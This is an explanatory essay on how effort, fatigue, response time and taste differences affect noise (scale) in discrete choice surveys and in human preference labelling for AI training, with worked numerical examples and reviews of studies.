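The study probably understates fatigue. A fifth of the participants dropped out, and part of the analysis excluded decisions made in under two seconds, the kind a tired person is most likely to make. The breaks between sessions matter even more, because nobody had to answer more than 16 questions per session. The study therefore cannot show how scale changes when someone makes 144 choices in one sitting.

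## Effort and how it is measured

Long series, large tasks and difficult trade-offs may all lower scale because people can put only limited effort into choosing. Trying harder can offset some of the difficulty, and people who don't care can choose badly even between two very simple options. Researchers cannot observe effort, so they record substitutes such as response time, which also depend on other things.

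### Scale as ability to choose

The economist Heiner argued in 1983 that people fall back on simplified strategies because there is a gap between their competence and the difficulty of their decisions. Mazzotta and Opaluch tested this in 1995 with options that differed on two to six attributes. According to Contu, they found that error variance rose when four or more attributes differed.

Heiner's argument can also imply less noise. According to a summary by Living Economics, uncertainty leads people to restrict themselves to a few actions, which makes them more predictable. For example, someone who can't judge attributes other than price may always pick the cheapest option. Her choices would then be very consistent, and in a logit model they would look like a strong dislike of paying.

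De Palma, Myers and Papageorgiou (1994), in *Rational Choice under an Imperfect Ability to Choose*, model a person who cannot compare all her possible choices at once. She moves from her current position towards higher utility, making errors inversely proportional to her ability to choose. Her choices go from random to perfect as that ability rises from zero. Choices in the logit change in the same way as scale rises from zero, so Swait and Adamowicz interpret scale as ability to choose. People with identical tastes can then choose very differently because some are better at choosing.

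*The Musgrave Lecture*, a set of slides on this kind of model, includes a formula for what extra ability is worth. If the errors are mistakes, a person's expected utility is V̄ = Σ P_i·V_i, and the lecture's formula gives

dV̄/dμ = Σ_i P_i·(V_i − V̄)²

With two options and a utility gap of g, the right-hand side is g²·P(1 − P). At a scale of 1, this is 0.0025 for a gap of 0.1, 0.42 for a gap of 2 and 0.17 for a gap of 5. A person gains most from extra ability at intermediate gaps, because mistakes lose her very little utility when the options are almost equally good, and she already chooses well when they are far apart.

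### The effort budget

Swait and Adamowicz add that people decide how hard to try. A person facing K choice problems spends effort E_k on problem k, within a total budget B:

E₁ + E₂ + … + E_K ≤ B

The decision maker's scale in each problem rises with effort and falls with complexity. Without effort, she picks each of J options with probability 1/J, however simple the task. She puts her effort where it yields the most utility, so she may think harder about dinner than about which cola to buy. Effort on one question also leaves less for the others, which gives people a reason to pace themselves in a long survey.

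Swait and Adamowicz do not specify how effort affects scale. Suppose a respondent can either skim a task or read it properly, and the better of two options gives her 2 more units of utility than the other. Reading lowers her utility by 0.3, because she could have used the effort elsewhere.

| Task | Scale if she skims | Scale if she reads | Gain from reading | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
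| Easy | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | Skim |
| Hard | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.45 | Read |
| Very hard | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.19 | Skim |

Her scale is 1 in the easy task, 1.2 in the hard one, where she tries harder, and 0.1 in the very hard one, where she gives up. If there is only a 50% chance that her answer affects what she gets, all the gains halve, so she skims every task and her scale falls from 1 to 0.4 to 0.1. Hypothetical surveys may therefore show more harm from complexity than real purchases would.

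A respondent may try harder on a more difficult task and still have a lower scale. Suppose instead that she can vary her effort smoothly, that scale equals effort divided by difficulty, and that each unit of effort lowers her utility by 0.2. She then spends 1.4 units on a task of difficulty 1 and 2.2 units on a task of difficulty 3, but her scale drops from 1.4 to 0.75. She makes no effort once difficulty reaches 5.

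Keller and Staelin proposed in 1987 that people's decisions improve with complexity up to a point. Swait and Adamowicz mention this as a possible explanation for the four data sets in which error variance fell as entropy rose, though entropy alone does not measure how hard people tried.

People who give up may not choose at random. In experiments by Tversky and Shafir, which Swait and Adamowicz cite, some people put off a difficult choice or took the default. If a survey offers the status quo as an option, giving up can look like a consistent preference for it.

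### Certainty, difficulty, checks and expertise

Swait and Adamowicz considered response times and self-reports to be weak proxies for mental effort and left effort out of the model they estimated. Later researchers have tried several such proxies.

Some surveys ask respondents how certain they are of each choice. Olsen and colleagues (2011, cited in Contu) suggest that certainty increases with the utility difference between the options. A respondent can therefore be certain after little thought if one option is clearly better. Certainty probably tracks the product of scale and utility difference more closely than effort.

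Cameron and co-authors asked people in a survey on health risks to rate how difficult each choice was. In *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, a project they have suspended, they report that the usual measures of complexity do not fully explain the ratings, which also depended on how close the options were in utility and on respondents' limited cognitive resources. The ratings describe how hard a choice felt, but a respondent may find a task easy because she barely read it.

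Researchers can also include a task with a dominant option as an attention check. Someone who answers at random passes one two-option check half the time, and three in a row 12.5% of the time. Passing isn't strong evidence of effort, because a dominant option is easy to find and a respondent could still skim the tasks that involve trade-offs.

Self-rated expertise is closer to a measure of ability. *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Feit, 2009) found that self-described experts on personal computers chose between them more consistently, and older respondents less consistently. But experts may also care more about computers, which would have the same effect on the estimates.

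### Response time in choice models

Online surveys can easily record response times, and an analyst can let scale depend on them. Börger (2016), in *Are Fast Responses More Random?*, tested this with a British survey about an offshore wind farm. Scale rose with response time at a diminishing rate, and extremely long times lowered it. Longer times made willingness-to-pay estimates more precise without changing them systematically. These effects remained when Börger controlled for respondents' stated certainty, so response time and certainty do not measure the same thing.

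Respondents who took longer paid attention to more of the attributes, which Börger takes as a sign of effort. They may therefore have differed from faster respondents in their attribute weights as well as their scale. Börger and Feit both used a generalized multinomial logit, which lets preferences and scale vary between people. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) cite a warning by Hess and Rose that this model may still fail to separate the two.

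Rose and Black, in *Means matter, but variance matter too*, used response time to explain how widely attribute weights vary between people. This variation is different from the variance of the logit error, since people with very different tastes can all choose carefully.

Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen (2018), in *The link between response time and preference, variance and processing heterogeneity*, expected fast answers to be noisier and found the opposite. They surveyed 592 Danes, who each made 12 choices between jars of honey. The average respondent needed five minutes for all 12, while almost a fifth took less than three minutes and a few took nearly half an hour. Campbell and colleagues divided people into fifths by total response time and estimated the share of each fifth with a relatively low scale, averaging over 90 models:

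| Fifth of respondents | Average total time | Share with low scale | Extra willingness to pay for Danish honey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2.5 minutes | 19% | 31.0 crowns |
| Second | 3.5 minutes | 24% | 30.7 crowns |
| Third | 4.2 minutes | 19% | 25.8 crowns |
| Fourth | 5.3 minutes | 23% | 27.4 crowns |
| Slowest | 9.4 minutes | 28% | 23.5 crowns |

The slowest fifth was the noisiest, although the pattern is uneven. Campbell and colleagues suggest that some slow respondents were distracted or doing something else, which the survey could not detect because it recorded only the time between clicks. Preferences also differed with response time. Discarding the fastest fifth as careless would remove one of the two least noisy groups and lower the average willingness to pay from 27.7 to about 26.8 crowns.

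The wind farm and honey results may differ because most people are familiar with honey and may gain little from studying the options for longer, whereas an offshore wind farm takes some thought to evaluate.

### Why fast answers are ambiguous

A fast answer may come from a careless person or an easy choice. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) lists evidence that close decisions take longer. Journal editors, for instance, take longer to decide on papers of borderline quality. In an online survey by Liu and Netzer, faster answers were associated with stronger approval of the chosen answer.

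Fast answers can look more reliable than slow ones, even when many of them are careless, if they come from easier choices. Suppose that a third of the fast answers in a survey are random, and that the rest come from attentive people facing a utility gap of 3. At a scale of 1, the attentive people pick the better option 95% of the time, so 80% of all fast answers are right. If the slow answers all come from attentive people facing a gap of 1, only 73% of them are right.

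Putting response time into the scale function creates a further problem because response time results from the same decision as the choice, whereas the researcher fixes the number of attributes before the respondent sees the task. Suppose that scale and the utility gap are both always 1, and that people answer faster when the gap they perceive at that moment, which includes random error, is larger. They pick the better option 73.1% of the time overall, but this share approaches 50% in their slowest answers and 88.1% in their fastest. An analyst who let scale depend on response time would wrongly conclude that scale ranges from 0 to 2.

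In the study by Campbell and colleagues, people who valued the honeys almost equally would have taken longer and chosen less predictably even if nothing had distracted them. This bias could explain part of what the study found. It cannot explain Börger's finding that slower answers were more consistent.

### What response times reveal about preferences

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows how to infer preferences when the form of the noise is unknown. It uses the link between how close two options are in utility and how quickly people choose between them. Without any assumption about the noise, choice shares alone cannot show which option has the higher average utility. For example, a commuter might prefer the train by 1 unit of utility on 60% of days and the bus by 3 units on the other 40%. She usually takes the train, but the bus is better by 0.6 units on average.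 A logit model rules out such asymmetric noise by assumption.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the noise averages out to zero, and that people decide faster when they feel a larger difference between the options at that moment, whichever option is ahead. The analyst doesn't need to know how much faster. The commuter's lopsided noise would then show in her response times, because she would choose the bus quickly and the train slowly.

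Let p be the share of choices for the train, F_train(t) the share of those choices that she makes within t seconds, and F_bus(t) the same for the bus. The train is at least as good as the bus if

p·F_train(t) ≥ (1 − p)·F_bus(t) for every t

and strictly better if the left side is also larger at some t. In other words, whatever time limit the analyst sets, the train must have at least as many choices as the bus within it. Here are two commuters who each choose 100 times:

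| Time limit | First commuter: train, bus | Second commuter: train, bus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 12, 5 | 3, 20 |
| 4 seconds | 35, 20 | 25, 34 |
| None | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |

If the train also leads at all the times in between, the first commuter prefers it. The second commuter's choices don't show which she prefers, because the bus leads early and the train leads at the end. Her quick bus choices are a reason to distrust the 60% share for the train, but they don't prove that she prefers the bus.

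When the logit is correct, this test gives the same ranking as the logit in a large enough sample, so little is lost by using it. The same holds for any symmetric noise, and random variation in response times does no harm if it is unrelated to utility.

An analyst who assumes symmetric noise can also rank options that the person never compared. Suppose a commuter takes the train over the bicycle 80% of the time and the bus over the bicycle 60% of the time. For each pair, the analyst finds the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times for the more frequent choice, where p is that choice's share. This is the time within which she made 25% of her train choices and, for the bus, 67% of her bus choices. If the train's time is shorter, she prefers the train to the bus. A logit with constant scale would rank them from the 80% and 60% shares alone, which could be wrong if one comparison is noisier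 than the other. In an application included in the version published in 2021, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report remarkably accurate predictions.

The method needs many observations of each pair, from one person or from a population whose average utility is being studied. *Response time and decision making*, which uses answers collected through a website, suggests that clear results require hundreds of people per question. Comparing response times across pairs also requires that the closeness of the two options be related to response speed in the same way for each pair. That relationship could change if people try harder on one pair than on another.

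Careless answers violate the assumption that a fast answer reflects a large difference. But if they split evenly between two options, they add equally to both sides of the inequality and should not affect the test for a single pair in a large sample. People who always click on the left would distort the test unless the researcher randomised which option appeared on the left.

Reading time is harder to deal with. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that researchers will have to distinguish it from decision time. Someone comparing two long texts may spend most of the recorded time reading, so a slow answer may mean only that the texts were long.

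## Telling noisier choices from changed preferences

Because effort is hard to observe, most claims that people choose less reliably in some tasks rest on the choices themselves. Suppose an analyst finds that a logit model fits worse in late tasks than in early ones, although the utility gaps should be about the same. To conclude that people have become noisier, she needs several premises:

1. People have similar tastes, or the model allows for their differences.
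2. Each person's tastes stay the same throughout the series.
3. People take account of the same attributes in late tasks as in early ones.
4. They don't retreat to the status quo to avoid a hard choice.
5. The place of an option on the screen doesn't affect whether they pick it.

If any of these is false, the model can fit worse although nobody's scale has fallen.

### Rival explanations

Differences in taste can look like noise. Suppose that the utility of a fast, expensive train is 3 units higher than that of a slow, cheap one for half of the commuters and 1 unit lower for the other half. At a scale of 1, 95.3% of the first half and 26.9% of the second take the fast train, or 61.1% overall. The average utility gap is 1, so an analyst who assumes that everyone has this gap will estimate a scale of 0.45. If late tasks contain more such trade-offs than early ones, her scale estimate will fall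 during the series.

A long series can also change what people care about. Krosnick (1999), in *Potential Drawbacks of Attribute-Based Stated Choice Studies*, reviews evidence that people give extra weight to whatever varies from one question to the next. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read five personality sketches and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. They almost ignored the share of engineers in the group the sketches came from, which was the same for all five. In later replications, people relied more on that share when they judged fewer sketches. A survey that keeps varying the price may likewise lead respondents to give price more weight.

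In the Lough Melvin fish survey, changes in preference explained the choices better than changes in scale. Campbell and colleagues found a log-likelihood of −7034.8 for a model that allowed some respondents' preferences to change between the early, middle and late tasks, and −7230.8 for one that allowed only scale to change. The model with changing preferences had only four more coefficients, far too few to account for a difference of 196. Allowing both kinds of change raised the log-likelihood by another 42, so some of the change looked like noise. By the last four tasks, the respondents whose preferences changed were much more sensitive to cost and no longer placed a significant value on saving the fish.

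Those people may have stopped caring about the fish, or they may have stopped reading that part of the question. Researchers call ignoring an attribute "attribute non-attendance", and they disagree about how common it is. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) cites a review of 32 articles in which an average of 30% of respondents ignored the cost, and another of 20 environmental studies in which the share was 60–90%.

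Both figures may be too high. Analysts often infer non-attendance from a model with two groups of people, one of which gives the attribute a weight of exactly zero. People who care only a little about cost can end up in the zero group. Hess, Stathopoulos and Campbell (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, estimated the weight in both groups instead of fixing one at zero. This model performed better in all three case studies and implied that non-attendance was much rarer or even absent.

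Choosing the status quo is another way to avoid effort. Oehlmann and colleagues found that respondents chose it more often when the survey had more tasks or when the options were similar. But a fall in scale can also raise the share of people who choose an unpopular status quo. If its utility is 1 lower than that of each of two equally good schemes, 15.5% of people choose it at a scale of 1 and 23.3% at a scale of 0.5. A fall in scale alone cannot raise that share above a third.

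The estimated utility of the status quo relative to the other options is more informative than its share of choices. A fall in scale moves this estimate and all the other coefficients towards zero. If people are retreating to the status quo, the estimate rises and may change from negative to positive.

A habit of clicking on the left is easy to mistake for noise when the researcher has randomised the sides, because the better option is on the left half the time. Suppose people click left without looking in 20% of tasks, and in the rest choose at a scale of 1 between options whose utilities differ by 1. They pick the better option 68.5% of the time, as if their scale were 0.78. The analyst can detect the habit by separating the two layouts, since people pick the better option 78.5% of the time when it is on the left and 58.5% when it is on the right.

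### The equal-shrinkage test

A pure fall in scale shrinks every coefficient by the same factor, including the constants for the status quo and for the left-hand side. Most of the rival explanations change some coefficients more than others. Here are invented coefficients for commuters who choose between trains:

| | Early tasks | Late tasks, if scale halves | Late tasks, if everyone ignores the fare |
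|---|---|---|---|
| Each minute of travel | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Each euro of fare | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Each change of train | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.60 |

Choices between a single pair of trains may not show whether scale has halved or commuters have started ignoring the fare. If one train is 15 minutes faster and 2 euros cheaper, 73.1% of commuters choose it in the early tasks. In the late tasks, its share falls to 62.2% if scale has halved and to 64.6% if commuters ignore the fare, so they seem less reliable either way. But if the faster train costs 2 euros more, its share falls from 55.0% to 52.5% if scale has halved and rises to 64.6% if commuters ignore the fare.

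Perhaps only some people stop looking at the fare, so its coefficient falls to −0.10 while the other coefficients stay the same. Willingness to pay to save an hour then doubles from 12 to 24 euros, whereas a fall in scale would leave it at 12.

Swait and Louviere proposed a likelihood-ratio test that compares separate models with a joint model in which only scale differs. Analysts can run it with standard software. In the train example, the separate models have six parameters in total and the joint model has four, so the test has two degrees of freedom.

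The test can easily miss that people are ignoring an attribute. Davis and colleagues simulated two groups of 5,000 people who each made one choice between three options with four attributes. The first group cared about all four attributes. The second ignored two of them and also chose more noisily. The test detected no difference in preferences (p = 0.9995) and gave the second group a scale of 0.32. The first group cared only slightly about the two attributes that the second ignored, so the second group's estimated weights on them (0.03 and −0.04) were almost exactly what a fall in scale alone would have produced.

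Small samples make it harder to tell noisier choices from changed preferences. In one of Davis and colleagues' real data sets, 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing areas. One reason had a coefficient of 0.69 when they picked the most important and −0.16 when they picked the least important. The test still did not reject the hypothesis that preferences were the same in both kinds of choice (p = 0.27), with a scale of 0.37 for the least important reasons. Davis and colleagues recommend that researchers report the coefficients at each group's own scale, so readers can see when one group has almost no measurable preferences.

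The test can also fail when people differ only in scale. Hindsley and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 906 Florida residents about restoring Sarasota Bay. In their model, one group uses every attribute and the other, with 24% of respondents, gives them all zero weight. They call this non-attendance, but a scale of zero is an equally accurate description. Allowing for this group made the tax coefficient 50% larger but the others only 20–28% larger, so the ordinary logit had shrunk the coefficients unequally.

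Random choosers distort large utility gaps more than small ones. If 24% of people choose at random and the rest have a scale of 1, a gap of 1 appears as 0.73 in the log-odds of the whole sample, while a gap of 3 appears as only 1.69, or 56% of its true size. The tax in the Sarasota survey went up to $350, so it probably produced some of the largest gaps. Unequal shrinkage is a reason to suspect that preferences changed, but a mixture of careful and careless people can also produce it.

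### Random scale across people

If people differ in both tastes and scale, a natural response is to let the model estimate both kinds of difference. Fiebig, Keane, Louviere and Wasi did this in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*. In a simple version, person n has the weights

β_n = μ_n(β + η_n)

where β is the average taste, η_n is her own deviation from it and μ_n is her scale. The deviations follow a normal distribution. The scale has to be positive, so its logarithm follows a normal distribution instead, and its average is fixed at 1. The analyst doesn't need to know anything about a person that would explain her scale.

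Fiebig and colleagues used ten data sets to compare models with random scale against a mixed logit with normally distributed weights. Random scale gave the better fit in all ten, on a measure that penalises extra coefficients. Their new model with random scale could represent both people who chose almost at random and people who cared about one attribute above everything else. Random scale accounted for more of the improvement in fit for choices about medical procedures and mobile phones than for choices about pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. They suggested tentatively that scale differs more between people when the options are complex.

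In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), Hess and Rose argue that such results can't show that scale varies. Choices depend only on the product of scale and taste, so we can learn from the data only how that product varies between people. A higher scale makes all of a person's coefficients larger, so differences in scale make the coefficients correlated across people. A mixed logit with correlated coefficients can represent this pattern without a separate scale parameter.

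They demonstrated this with 17,020 choices between routes by 2,197 Danes. Each route had a travel time and a cost, and the logarithms of the two weights followed normal distributions:

| Model | Coefficients | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tastes, constant scale | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| Independent tastes, random scale | 5 | −9,326.5 |
| Correlated tastes, constant scale | 5 | −9,326.7 |
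| Correlated tastes, random scale | 6 | −9,323.9 |

The model in the third row gives everybody the same scale and fits just as well as the model that lets scale vary. The two are the same model written in two ways, and the tiny difference in fit comes from the simulation used to estimate them. An analyst who compared only the top two rows would find overwhelming evidence that scale varies, with estimates implying that someone one standard deviation above the median has 6.4 times the median scale.

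With normally distributed weights, adding random scale improved the log-likelihood by 307 even when the model already allowed tastes to be correlated. Hess and Rose point out that multiplying a normal variable by a positive random one gives a distribution with longer tails, and that shape may simply fit the data better. The same explanation could apply to all ten of Fiebig and colleagues' data sets.

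Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, add that tastes are often correlated for ordinary reasons. For example, buyers of efficient appliances who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing. The generalised multinomial logit, as researchers usually apply it, has a single parameter for correlation, which captures both this link and any real differences in scale. Keane and Wasi (2016), two of the model's inventors, acknowledge in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?* that some readers may prefer to treat the model as just another distribution of tastes.

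### Scale that depends on randomised features

Hess and Rose make an exception for models in which scale depends on measured features of the person or the task, such as the heteroscedastic logit. They warn that even in these models, differences in taste that the model leaves out may be mistaken for differences in scale.

Randomisation removes much of this danger. When tasks come in random order, differences in taste between people cannot create a false effect of position. Randomising the number of attributes offers less protection, because an added attribute gives people more to read and also brings in their tastes for that attribute.

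Even with randomisation, the estimated effect can be the wrong size. In the earlier example of commuters with utility gaps of 3 and −1, halving everyone's scale lowers the share choosing the fast train only from 61.1% to 59.8%, because the two halves of the sample move in opposite directions. An analyst who assumes common tastes would conclude that scale had fallen by 12% rather than 50%. She should therefore let the weights vary between people as well.

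A random task order can establish that being late in the series changed people's choices, but not whether the choices became noisier or people started to ignore the fare. The equal-shrinkage test is still necessary, and so is a check on the constants for the status quo and the left-hand option.

### Asking the same question twice

A more direct check is to repeat a task. If a person chooses A over B with probability p, and her two answers are independent, they agree with probability

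p² + (1 − p)²

The first term is the chance that she picks A twice, and the second is the chance that she picks B twice. For a utility gap of 1, she repeats her choice 60.7% of the time at a scale of 1 and 53.0% at a scale of 0.5. These rates are so close that telling them apart takes many repeated choices.

Repeating a choice is a good way to separate noise from differences in taste. In the example with two kinds of commuter, 61.1% choose the fast train overall. If all commuters were alike, their repeated answers would agree 52.5% of the time. But commuters with a gap of 3 give the same answer twice 91.0% of the time, and those with a gap of −1 do so 60.7% of the time, for an average of 75.8%. The extra agreement comes from stable reasons for choosing that a model treating all commuters alike misses. Repeated choices therefore measure the error that comes from people's own inconsistency,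 separately from the error that comes from what the researcher doesn't know about them.

A single agreement rate still depends on the product of scale and utility gap. To detect a change, the researcher can repeat some pairs within the early tasks, some within the late tasks, and some across the two. For a gap of 1 and an initial scale of 1, the agreement rates are:

| | Both early | Both late | One early, one late |
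|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 60.7% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Scale halves | 60.7% | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| The preference reverses | 60.7% | 60.7% | 39.3% |

If a preference reverses between the two halves of the series, people remain as consistent as before within each half, but their later choices disagree with their earlier ones. A weakened preference is harder to tell apart from noisier choices. If the difference in utility between two options falls from 1 to 0.5, agreement rates are the same as if the difference had stayed at 1 and scale had halved. The researcher then has to check whether the differences shrank by the same proportion across many pairs.

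Remembering earlier answers makes people look more reliable than they are. Suppose a person whose answers would agree 53.0% of the time without memory remembers her first answer in 30% of repeats and gives it again. Her answers now agree 67.1% of the time, and the formula implies that she picks the better option 79% of the time instead of the true 62%. If she remembers less as she tires, agreement will fall even if her scale stays the same.

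A longer interval between repeats reduces the effect of memory, but it also gives a respondent's preferences more time to change. Researchers can instead give the same tasks early to some people and late to others. Campbell and colleagues mention a 2001 study by Carlsson and Martinsson that did this and found no evidence of learning or fatigue. This design avoids the effect of memory altogether, but it can't show whether each person would make the same choice twice.

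Repeating a question cannot detect a stable bias. Someone who always clicks on the left gives the same answer every time if the layout stays the same. Swapping the sides reveals this bias because she then picks the other option. But swapping does not reveal the bias of a rater who always prefers the longer of two AI responses. She will choose the same response however often the researcher asks, even when the shorter one is better.

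## Long annotation sessions

Over 8 to 18 survey questions, people's choices usually become slightly more consistent, and any later decline is small. AI developers can't safely infer from this either that their raters don't tire or that they tire badly over hundreds of judgements. Position in the sequence may affect raters differently, because they read more, practise for longer and may lose the work if they are careless.

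### Number of judgements and reading load

People choosing between jars of honey in the Danish survey took about 25 seconds per task. Raters of AI responses usually need longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each made 100 judgements of helpfulness, averaging 57 seconds per judgement, excluding long pauses. Raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds to say which of two long responses to a difficult prompt they preferred. Experts comparing paintings for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had median times of 21–28 seconds per pair.

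| Material | Time per judgement | Judgements in an hour | Time for 16 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short video clips | 3–5 seconds | 720–1,200 | about 1 minute |
| Paintings | 21–28 seconds | 129–171 | 6–7 minutes |
| Jars of honey | 25 seconds | 144 | 7 minutes |
| AI responses | 57 seconds | 63 | 15 minutes |
| Long AI responses | 419 seconds | 9 | 112 minutes |

Depending on how long each judgement takes, the 16th can come after one minute or after nearly two hours. Researchers cannot easily tell from surveys whether people tire with the number of questions or with the time spent, because both increase together. If fatigue depends on time, a 16-task survey about honey involves only as much work as a single comparison of long responses.

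Raters also work for much longer than survey respondents. Eighteen participants in *The urban right to AI* (2026) made 42,235 comparisons of images of public spaces in five two-week batches, an average of more than 2,000 each. The painting experts each spent about seven hours comparing pairs. Survey research on long series consists mainly of one study with 96 tasks and another that split 144 tasks into nine sessions, so it offers almost no evidence about choices made in the third hour of a sitting.

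The early rise in scale probably carries over to annotation, since a new rater also has to learn how the task works. But this learning may affect only the first few of a thousand judgements, and developers often train raters beforehand.

### Several responses at once

A rater can save reading time by ranking several responses to one prompt instead of comparing each pair separately. If comparing two long responses takes about 419 seconds, or about 210 seconds per response, she can work through nine responses in about half an hour. Comparing all 36 pairs separately would take more than four hours. But the 36 labels derived from the ranking all come from the same half hour, and if she misreads one response, up to eight of them may be wrong.

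Judging several qualities at once also adds to annotators' load. *The urban right to AI* reports that showing six criteria at once increased fatigue and reduced usability, so participants saw three at a time. These problems do not necessarily mean that participants' choices had become noisier.

### Practice over weeks

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of long-term work, found almost no decline in accuracy. It analysed about nine million image annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It followed people who had completed at least 100 tasks and measured their accuracy against the majority vote of other workers. The median worker who described images did 349 tasks, which took about 23 hours.

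| Work | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers (yes or no) | 88.1% | 89.0% |

A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Workers also got faster with experience.

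Hata and colleagues' results are good evidence against slow deterioration over weeks, but weaker evidence about fatigue within a session. They measured each annotation's position as the share of the worker's total output that came before it, so someone who tired every evening and recovered overnight would produce a flat line. Workers could also stop whenever they liked, and most stopped early. Only 177 of the 3,913 people who checked answers reached 100 tasks.

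Practice on a more subjective task gave mixed results. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each person labelled about 205 dialogues over four weeks, including the same 30 at the beginning and the end. The average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. Agreement between annotators rose slightly among the psychologists and communication experts and stayed flat among the rest, and the overall change was not significant. Language models trained on the later labels did slightly better than those trained on the earlier ones.

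Some of the improvement may have come from a question-and-answer session after the first 30 texts, and some of the speed from having seen the texts before. The annotators' ratings of their own workload rose by about a fifth, but the quality of their labels did not fall.

### Pay and monitoring

Survey respondents usually get the same reward however carelessly they answer, but employers may check raters' work. In *Play Favorites* (2025), in-house annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks lost the task, and others redid their work. The risk of losing the task might keep tired raters careful.

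Hata and colleagues randomly varied how accurate work had to be for acceptance, and whether workers could see how they were doing, in a study of 1,134 workers. The workers did not adjust their quality to the threshold, but those who fell short of a strict threshold tended to leave. Monitoring of this kind improves the data by changing who stays, so it doesn't help when a good rater gets tired late in a long session.

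Preferences are also harder to monitor than facts. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) point out that preference data have no ground-truth labels to check against. A developer can mix in golden questions with known answers, but these work best when one response is clearly better. If that response is also the longer one, a tired rater who always picks the longer response will still pass the check.

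### Raters' agreement with themselves

Raters often change their answers when they see the same item again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons (95% interval about 57% to 79%). If all the pairs had the same utility gap and ties are set aside, the agreement formula implies that participants picked the better response 80% of the time.

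Judgements of "slightly better" were less consistent than judgements of "much better", and the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgements. Small utility gaps would produce this difference in consistency even if the annotators' attention never varied.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeats in PRISM, an existing data set in which people score AI responses from their own conversations. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI models on human judgements such as preference labels.) The scores one person gave to nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases.

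In 44 of the 136 cases, the exchanges were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as showing no real preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. There is so little to judge in such an exchange that scores could vary without fatigue, and the study didn't relate the variation to time on task.

*Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability* (Abercrombie et al., 2023) found that people who labelled hate speech agreed with their own earlier labels less often than researchers usually assume. By contrast, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that ratings were very stable when raters saw some pairs of responses again after a long delay, with the sides swapped. But these raters were judging how similar the responses were, which involves less personal taste than judging which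 is better.

None of these studies separates early repeats from late ones. They show that raters are inconsistent, which would be true even without fatigue.

### Changes over time and with order

Few studies track preference labels by time on task. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) does so with 15 professionals who compared AI responses in long sessions. Five simply chose a response, five used a five-point scale, and five used a new method based on fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership. The paper reports that quality declined much less with the new method than with simple choices, which implies that it declined somewhat with simple choices. But each method had its own five raters, so one or two people who tired easily could have produced the difference.

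The steepest decline comes from sentiment annotation. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Runs of identical labels also grew longer, which might mean the students had stopped thinking about each tweet.

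The evidence for fatigue is weaker than it looks. Average runs of identical labels rose from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, but randomly ordering the labels with the same overall frequencies would have produced runs of about 1.6. The students sped up mainly before agreement fell. The late batches also coincided with deadlines and exams, and the students spread those batches over more days.

The best predictor of agreement was how close in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share similar energy levels and interpretations. A simpler possibility is that the students sometimes sat together and talked. The software hid their labels from each other, but three people working separately would probably not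 reach the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times. If they did work together, agreement might have fallen mostly because they stopped doing so.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found a change between days but none within a session. Two people labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, marking some as annoying. One annotator's rate for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, but was flat within each batch. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator kept the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. Annotators may settle on a slightly different standard each time they start work, and an analyst who looked only at the overall trend could mistake this for fatigue.

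The items a person has just seen can also affect the next judgement. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts, the next one seemed more objective. The paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. Side-by-side comparisons may be less vulnerable, because a change in the annotator's standard that affects both responses equally doesn't change which one they judge better.

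### Noise and drift

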